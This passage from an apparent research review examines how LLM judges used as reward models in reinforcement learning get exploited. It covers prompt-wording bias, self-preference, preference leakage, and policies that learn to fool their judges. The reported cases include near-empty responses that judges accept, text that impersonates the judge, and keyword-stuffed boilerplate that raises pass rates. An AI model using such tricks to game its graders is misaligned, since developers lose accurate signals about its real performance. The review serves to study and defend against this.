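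- The tie rate is the share of answer pairs with equal rewards. In the earlier example of eight answers, six had a reward of 0.8, so 15 of the 28 pairs were tied, or 53.6%.
- The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

| Choice of format | Comparisons where it did best | Effect on ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings from 0 to 10, not true/false | 10 of 16 | Fewer in all 8 settings |
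| Verdict before critique, not after it or without one | 12 of 16 | No consistent effect |
| All criteria in one call, not separate calls | 6 of 16 | More in 7 of 8 settings |

The advantage that ratings had with gpt-oss-20b didn't carry over to Qwen2.5-3B, where they did better in only three of eight comparisons.

The benefit of putting the verdict first seems to contradict Wahi's result, where putting the rationale first worked better. The results may differ because of the strength of the judge. Putting the verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B, but in only four with gpt-oss-20b. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then stick to it. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient, including towards answers that failed the criterion. This leniency could matter in longer runs, where the policy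 has more time to exploit it.

The tie statistics predict training results less well than one might expect. When Qwen2.5-3B judged all the criteria of science questions in one call, the uniform-group rate for one policy rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. A third of the groups contributed nothing to training, yet the trained policy's scores on the two science tests fell only from 0.516 to 0.494 and from 0.558 to 0.547. In another setting, removing the critique raised the uniform-group rate on medical questions from 6.2% to 38.8% with almost no effect on the policy's scores. The rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not represent the rest of training. Still, these cases make me less confident that ratings train better policies simply because they break ties.

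### A fixed prompt gives the policy something to learn

In a one-off evaluation, an unlucky choice of wording shifts some scores. In training, the policy gets thousands of chances to learn which answers that wording favours. Let $b_0(x,y)$ be the judge's bias averaged over all acceptable wordings, and let $d_w(x,y)$ be the extra bias under wording $w$. The expected score is then

$$q(x,y) + b_0(x,y) + d_w(x,y)$$

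If the wording stays the same for the whole run, the wording-specific bias $d_w$ is constant, just like the shared bias $b_0$, and training selects for both. If the developer draws a new wording at each step, $d_w$ averages to zero and acts as noise, but $b_0$ remains.

The earlier example with three kinds of answer shows how much this could matter. On the 70% of prompts that the policy can't solve, it writes either ordinary or persuasive wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts the persuasive ones 90% of the time under one wording but only 10% of the time under four others, the same rate as for ordinary wrong answers. With the same $\beta$ as before, the tilted policy gives these shares of persuasive wrong answers:

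| Wording during training | Share after training |
| --- | --- |
| The bad wording throughout | 50% |
| One of the good wordings throughout | 1% |
| A random one of the five at each step | 2.7% |

A developer who picks one wording at random and keeps it would end up with 10.8% persuasive answers on average. Varying the wording gives a lower share because training's tilt toward an answer grows exponentially with its average score, and the judge accepts persuasive answers only 26% of the time on average. But if the judge accepts them 90% of the time under all five wordings, the share rises to 50% however often the wording changes.

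Within a step, the judge needs to grade all the answers in a GRPO group with the same prompt wording. Otherwise, an answer could score higher just because its prompt was more lenient. The developer could also score each answer under all five wordings and average the results, which gives the same expected reward with less noise but takes five times as many calls.

Wahi gives an example of optimisation against a fixed judge. The judge compared an agent's explanations of contract problems with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. The optimiser changed a prompt rather than a model's weights, but reinforcement learning could reward the same trick. Rewording the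 judge's instructions would help only if some versions gave the terms less weight.

### Experiments that vary what the judge rewards

No published experiment seems to have reworded a judge's instructions during training and measured whether exploitation fell. The closest is by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, who varied which criteria counted towards the reward. At each step, they removed a random share of each prompt's criteria and used the same remaining criteria for every answer in the group. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold judge, graded the policy on separate test questions with full rubrics. For the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, the averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

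| Criteria removed | Gold score, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Gold score, science | Wrongly credited, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

"Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected. Removing criteria reduced exploitation but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score still dropped 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. In medicine, removing about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than removing none.

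The science result is fairly convincing, but the medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medicine with half the criteria removed. The two runs had gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, and the run without dropout scored 23.2. The 3.1-point gap between two runs with the same settings is larger than the 2-point gain in the table.

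Dropout also works differently from rewording. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes the expected advantage only by a constant factor. It adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Rewording would change the expected reward by averaging out $d_w$, so we can't use the gain from dropout to estimate the gain from rewording. Both methods would also leave a bad criterion in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to address this limitation of dropout by repairing the rubric before training.

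Another result suggests that rewording alone may have a limited effect. Rubrics often contain several criteria that ask for nearly the same thing in different words. When Yang and colleagues removed similar criteria together, the gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than when they removed criteria independently. They attribute this to near-copies, which keep rewarding the same shortcut if left in the rubric. If so, at least some shortcuts work under more than one wording. However, the groups also included criteria that were related but not equivalent, and in the setting with repeat runs, the better run with independent removal beat both runs with grouped removal.

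Experiments with several judges also suggest that simply averaging the judges' scores may not be enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions and found that averaging did no better than using the best single judge. They got better results by giving confident judges more weight and excluding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed from the update. A developer could similarly try excluding answers whose scores change a lot when the instructions are reworded.

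*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests a way for developers who can use only one wording to avoid an unusual one. A language model reads one of five similar sets of instructions and predicts whether the resulting score would match at least three of the five. A typical wording should have a small $d_w$, but the policy can still exploit any bias that all five share.

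## Do judges favour outputs like their own, and does training make this worse?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards outputs from related models, such as other sizes or versions of the judge. Both biases come from the judge model itself, so rewording the instructions can't remove them. They could matter in training, where the policy and the judge are sometimes related models or even, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, the same network.

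Much of the research on self-preference goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. They measured self-preference by comparing the scores a judge gave its own summaries with those it gave to others. This measure does not account for the possibility that a strong model may prefer its own outputs because they are better.

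### Separating bias from quality

Answer keys are the simplest way to tell whether a judge prefers its own answer because it is better or just because it is its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at pairs where only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a competition mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

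Some of that 86% may not be self-preference, because a judge that got a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It then compares the judge's average probability of choosing each wrong answer, rather than its final verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54% and other models' with 34%, which leaves 20 percentage points of self-preference, though from only 20 questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was −5 points. Across all the tests, the control removed an average of 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the original findings lost statistical significance.

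Guessing can also produce very large estimates of self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared judges' verdicts with the combined verdict of three strong models and found that Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 42 points. A judge that guesses will give its own answers a win rate of 50%, however bad they are. Qwen2.5-0.5B was probably guessing, because in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time.

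When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries using their control, the self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo became negative, at −18 to −23 points. This may overstate the reversal, because the control ensures only that both summaries were worse than the same rival summary. The other model's summary could still have been better than the judge's own.

The control changes the explanation for the judge's preference more than it changes the risk in training. If a judge often favours wrong answers like its own because it can't tell that they are wrong, it will still reward a policy built from the same model for giving them.

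Where no answer key exists, human ratings can take its place. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models, and then had the same nine models score them. Leaving out the constants for the overall level and for each quality being rated, their regression for judge $j$ and an answer $y$ with human score $H_y$ is

$$J_j(y) = \delta_j + \beta_j H_y + \gamma_j\,\mathbb{I}[\text{own}] + \lambda_j\,\mathbb{I}[\text{same family}] + \varepsilon$$

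The first two terms allow for judges that are stricter than people or use the scale differently. $\gamma_j$ is the judge's preference for its own answers, and $\lambda_j$ is its preference for answers from other models in its family, which takes one value per family. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

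The biases were around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so the biases were small but large enough to change a ranking. These estimates may be slightly too high, because human ratings contain errors, and any quality difference that the ratings miss can be counted in $\gamma_j$.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much larger biases in both directions. They used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in pairs written by other models. The differences ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges had a positive bias, nine a negative one, and three were close to zero.

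The subtraction corrects for judges whose choice depends on the order of the answers, but not for a judge's general preferences. In a pair written by other models, either answer can count as the target, so the baseline is on average just half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. If a judge favours long answers and writes the longest ones, it gets a positive score even if it would favour those answers just as much from another model.

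### Comparing judges on the same answers

A crossed panel deals with this problem by having several judges assess the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four, producing 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the study measures only preference for a judge's own model family. The second and third columns of this table show how often judges chose each family's answers. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as half a win.

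| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Family preference (points) | Simple comparison (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

The last column compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair on this measure, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When different judges are compared on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi show the same preference for their own family. In generalizability theory, this comparison isolates the judge-candidate interaction.

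Judges favoured outputs like their own by 6.7 points on average, and controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce this preference. Position bias probably lowers the figure, since 55% of verdicts flipped when the order of the outputs was reversed and so added nothing to it. But all four model families date from 2024 and the prompts were open-ended, so the results may not apply to newer judges or to mathematics.

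*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges and found no self-preference on average. To avoid differences in writing style, the study had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The raw differences ranged from Kimi K2.6, which scored its own selections 1.09 points above others', to Qwen3.6-35B, which scored its own 0.90 points below. But most judges gave Kimi's selections high scores. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably.

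### Why would a judge favour similar outputs?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges recognise their own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using five judges and reading comprehension questions. They looked at pairs of answers in which the judge's own was wrong and the other was right. Judges were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when they identified it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

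Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their answers less often and also chose them less often. The same edits had much less effect on the verdicts of judges that had written neither answer, so the edits probably didn't just make the answers worse.

A stronger version of the same idea instead increased both recognition and self-preference. In this version, the judge first paraphrased the rival answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Without differences in style, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with, both when asked which was better and when asked which it had written. Agreement could therefore explain part of the 0.63 correlation too. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to questions from the same dataset, self-preference was negative for two of three judges and positive, at 6.5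 points, for the third.

Telling a judge that an output is its own can still raise the score it gives. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's. All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own, by about 0.4 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Developers can easily avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the judge's instructions.

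Low perplexity is another possible cause. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and text resembling the model's own writing tends to be less surprising. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or part of one) a typical probability of 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in answers from other families. A judge's odds of choosing an answer were 35% higher when the answer came from the judge's own family, and 12% higher after adjusting for this difference in probability. This suggests that familiarity matters, but the study did not vary perplexity while keeping quality fixed, and clear writing could be both more predictable and better.

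Shared training data could produce both the familiarity and the agreement. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different models on the same data and found that self-preference fell in both, presumably because their answers became more alike. They also had a third model rewrite both models' answers in a common style. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting cut estimated self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

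### Preference leakage

Training data can also link a policy to a judge from a different family. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Llama model on answers written by GPT-4o, then uses GPT-4o as the judge. The policy has learned some of the patterns in GPT-4o's answers, so the judge may overrate it. Li, Sun and colleagues called this problem preference leakage in a 2026 paper of that name. To establish that a judge is independent, the developer therefore needs to know which models wrote the policy's training data, as well as which models are the policy and the judge.

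Preference leakage can make a policy look better than a competitor that learned from other data. Its effect on reinforcement learning is less direct, because a bias shared by a whole GRPO group cancels out. Leakage affects the update only when some answers in the group resemble the judge's writing more than others do. Training would then favour those answers and move the policy towards the judge's style. The same applies to self-preference and family preference.

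### A model trained on its own verdicts

The clearest evidence about training comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which used self-play to train Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. The training code paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Zhou used an answer key only to check the results.

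On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 over three repetitions of the experiment, while the policy's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. By the end, the judge passed more than four times as many answers as were correct.

Training changed the answers as well as the judge's standard. On a subset of 128 problems, the original, frozen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 0.03.

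Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and asking for a short structured answer. About 80% of the policy's answers were wrong in this setup, which left room for a large gap, since the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy reasoned normally on a related set of problems, its accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, but there were far fewer of them.

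Zhou then gave the policy's answers to judges that had not been used in training. The figures below are the shares of wrong answers accepted in one of the three repetitions.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
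| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even the strict panel in the last row accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, and the average over the three repetitions was 65%. Using that panel as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

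A second policy, Gemma 3 12B, gave less consistent results. When it learned from its own verdicts, its pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy. The pass rate did not rise in the other two. Zhou had Qwen3-4B re-score the answers from two of the three affected runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to more than 60%.

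Self-recognition explains little of this. Both answers in each DPO pair came from the same policy, so a general preference for its own writing would not have led the judge to accept one over the other. Judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers, although the answers were not their own. A shared preference for answers that look right fits these results better. The wrong answers they accepted were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average after training, so padding does not explain the result. All the judges were fairly small open models, though, and may have acquired this preference from similar training data. Larger judges might share it less.

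### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when unsure did not help much. With this prompt, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout, but the share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%. Both figures come from the 128-problem subset, which contained about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one accepted error.

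The method works because a judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them without seeing the policy's answer, so the limit is 7%. Its false-positive rate under the earlier prompt was 71.9%, so it can't have been solving the problems independently, regardless of its instructions.

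More opportunity to reason may also have helped, in addition to the order. The same model solved only about 20% of problems as a policy with its reasoning suppressed, so the judge must have had more opportunity to reason. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems independently had a limit of 2,048 and its thinking mode was on. Reasoning before a verdict has had mixed effects in other studies. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control that Roytburg and colleagues added, however, the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

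Zhou also based the reward on whether the policy's answer matched the judge's own solution, this time hiding the policy's answer from the judge until the comparison. Over three repetitions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same. The method requires a judge that can solve the problems, and the answers must be short enough to match exactly. Zhou also tried a version for programming tasks, in which the judge committed to its own solution before picking the best of 16 programs. This made the results slightly worse for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and better for one with 8 billion.

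### Is a judge from another family safer?

The table of outside judges may overstate how much better Llama resists the policy's errors than the Qwen judges do, because its figures come from the repetition with the least transfer. A panel that requires unanimity can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member does. The panel, which includes Llama, accepted 65% on average, so Llama must have accepted at least that share on average, compared with 48% before training in the repetition shown.

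The best test would be to train the same policy with judges from different families and track the false-positive rate over time. There is little evidence of this kind. Zhou trained the Qwen policy with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and found a gap between pass rate and accuracy of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over three repetitions. With the policy as its own judge, the gap on the same 128 problems was 0.61. Both gaps were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether one grew faster than the other.

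Llama was also the stricter judge from the start. Applying each judge's initial acceptance rates to the 128 problems gives starting gaps of about 0.26 for Llama and 0.44 for the policy's own verdicts. The gaps then grew by roughly 0.14 and 0.17, and this difference in growth is well within the variation between repetitions. Most of Llama's apparent advantage therefore comes from its lower initial false-positive rate, which could have little to do with its model family.

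Zhou's programming test supports the same conclusion, although it involved selection rather than training. Each judge selected from the same sets of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. The judges' pass rate for the selected programs exceeded the true pass rate by 0.59 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own work, by 0.52 with Gemma 3 12B and by 0.38 with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was therefore a safer judge than Gemma, even though it comes from the same family as the policy. For Llama, the difference was −0.11 with strict instructions and +0.72 with lenient ones, so the wording of the instructions mattered more than whether the judge was related to the policy.

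## What happens in training when answers can be checked?

Zhou could tell how often the judges were wrong because GSM8K comes with an answer key. Most controlled studies of exploitation use mathematics for this reason. Researchers train the policy on the judge's rewards and use the answer key only to check which answers were correct.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that training records can't replace an answer key for checking the judge's verdicts. The training algorithm receives only the verdicts, so it would make the same updates and leave identical logs whether every answer the judge accepted was correct or half of them were wrong.

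Answer keys have errors of their own, but few of them are false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A program that checked answers against the key rejected 10.4% of the correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. (A key that contains only final answers will also credit a correct result that came from faulty reasoning.)

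A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the judge's reward caused it. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, possibly because the problems were already in its training data. The more careful studies therefore also train the same policy with random rewards or with rewards from the answer key.

### A policy that stopped answering

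*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known failure, in a run where Qwen2.5-72B judged a policy with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. The judge received each question with the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to check whether the response matched the answer.

During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only a two-word heading introducing its thought process. For almost all the others, it wrote that it would give a step-by-step solution and then stopped. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses. The small KL penalty used in the run didn't prevent the collapse.

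This judge would have passed an ordinary validation test. On 500 responses from a model that attempted to answer the questions, its verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and the word "solution" in several languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and Llama 3 70B 80.6%. Larger judges didn't always accept fewer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while the 7B version accepted 12.6%.

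One possible explanation is that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's response. Tests that removed the question from the judge's instructions support this. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B accepted none of the empty responses on GSM8K, down from 87.6%, and 2.8% on competition mathematics, down from 78.7%. The same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-domain reasoning questions. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five votes was less dependable, lowering the 72B judge's overall rate to 50.9% but raising the 7B judge's to 40.4%.

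### Training judges to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues also trained more robust judges. They started with 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled correct or wrong, and added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labelled wrong. A 7B judge fine-tuned on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any one question set. It still agreed closely with people, with a kappa of 0.90.

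Most of the drop in the average seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from the cut-off solutions. A judge fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 responses accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the 7B model without fine-tuning, though that model had different instructions. The cut-off solutions made more difference to the worst case, which was 11.5% without them.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against these judges, but Gupta and Joshi summarise later experiments that did test this kind of defence in training. With an unprotected judge, 5 of 10 runs on competition problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance partly decides whether a policy finds such a loophole. (*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict this before training, which is the subject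 of a later section.)

Fine-tuning the judge on known triggers cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems. But a new search found other short strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

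A collapse like this is easy to notice because the responses become extremely short. But a policy can also exploit a judge with answers that look normal.

### Two policies and eight judges

Wang paired two policies with eight judges from different model families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and used an answer key to track the judges' errors. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. After fine-tuning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible pairs, with two to four runs each. Each run lasted 150 to 250 GRPO steps and used no KL penalty.

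Each judge saw the problem and the solution, but no correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. Its raw score $G$ is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Wang calibrated the judges at step 0 by fitting two constants, $a$ and $b$, for each one, so that

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aG+b)}}$$

approximated the probability that an answer from the starting policies was correct. This number was the reward. Calibration puts the judges on a common scale without changing which answers each one prefers.

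To count false positives, Wang set each pair's threshold so that 80% of the policy's correct answers passed at step 0. The share of wrong answers that also passed, $\mathrm{FPR}_0$, ranged from 16% to 56%. Because this starting rate varied so much between judges, Wang measured exploitation with the "fooled fraction."

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

which is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B and the 0.5B policy, whose false-positive rates appeared in an earlier section, $h$ was (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.37.

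The onset of exploitation is the first step at which $h$ reaches 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. The next table gives the results for the 0.5B policy. AUC, measured at step 0, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Acceptance is the share of all held-out answers that pass the threshold.

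| Judge | AUC | Acceptance, step 0 to 150 | Accuracy, step 0 to 150 | Onset (step) | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 14 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.11 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.21 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.30 | 23 | 0.67 |
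| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 49 | 0.37 |

By the end of training with the two weakest judges, the policy got nearly every answer wrong, but the judges accepted nearly all of them. The results for the 1.5B policy were less extreme. Its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43 with the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge and stayed at 0.61 with the 7B one. The average gain in accuracy never exceeded 0.04, about one standard error, for any of the 12 pairs.

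Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the policy gives the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the answer key had marked wrong. The policy set the problem up incorrectly in 127 of them, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28. In the 11 pairs where the judge was at least as large as the policy, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so padding doesn't explain the judges' mistakes.

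A few of the 220 were in fact correct, but the program that extracted the final answers had misread them. In a larger check of 300 such answers, 5.7% had the same error. Most of these errors came from the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. Correcting them lowers that pair's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37, the same as for the 0.5B policy with this judge.

### Did the policies learn any mathematics?

Flat accuracy could mean that the judge's reward taught the policy nothing, or that 150 steps were too few for such small models to learn from any reward. To find out which, Wang trained both policies with the answer key as the reward, running each twice, and tested them on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. This policy's lack of progress under the judges was therefore due to their rewards.

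The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, and the interval includes zero, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress. But the training recipe alone doesn't explain the large drops in the table, to 0.09 or 0.02. When the reward came from the answer key, the policy's accuracy on the 200 held-out problems was still 0.32 at step 150.

A developer watching the training answers would have seen apparent progress. With six of the seven judges, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's training answers rose from about 0.22 to a peak between 0.29 and 0.47. The policy samples these answers at random, so it sometimes misses a solution that it would find with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. The held-out accuracies above use greedy decoding.

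Wang found that, at step 50, the 0.5B policy trained with the Qwen2.5 3B judge had gained 0.13 in accuracy on the held-out problems when sampling, but only 0.004 with greedy decoding. The 1.5B policy had gained 0.23 and 0.035, respectively. Most of the apparent progress was therefore sharpening: random samples had become more like the answers the policy already gave with greedy decoding. Sharpening also occurred by step 50 when the reward came from the answer key, so it is not a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. The intervals still allow for a real improvement of up to 0.06 for the 0.5B policy and 0.09 for the 1.5B policy.

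### The judge's lead or the judge's accuracy?

Wang designed the experiment to test two explanations for how fast and how far exploitation goes. The gap view is that it depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy, while the judge view is that it depends on the judge's accuracy, whatever the policy's ability. If the gap view is right, a judge that works well for one policy may fail for a stronger one, and judges will have to improve along with the models they train. The judge view is more hopeful because, if it is right, a small but accurate judge could train a larger policy.

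The best evidence for the gap view comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level, soon passed it and peaked at 72.6%. It then fell while the policy's reward kept rising, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key declined steadily. A policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%.

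The policy in this experiment learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, exploitation was faster. (The experiment served as the baseline for a study of debate training, which a later section covers.)

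A plausible mechanism is also that a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. But weakening the judge reduced both its accuracy and its capability relative to the policy, so the faster exploitation that Kenton and colleagues found would be expected under either view.

The best evidence for the judge view is a case where the judge's reward worked about as well as the answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7B policy for 100 steps with a 27B judge that had no access to the correct answers. They had calibrated the judge on about 1,000 labelled answers from other models. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. There was no sign that the policy exploited the judge, as the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's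 true accuracy throughout training.

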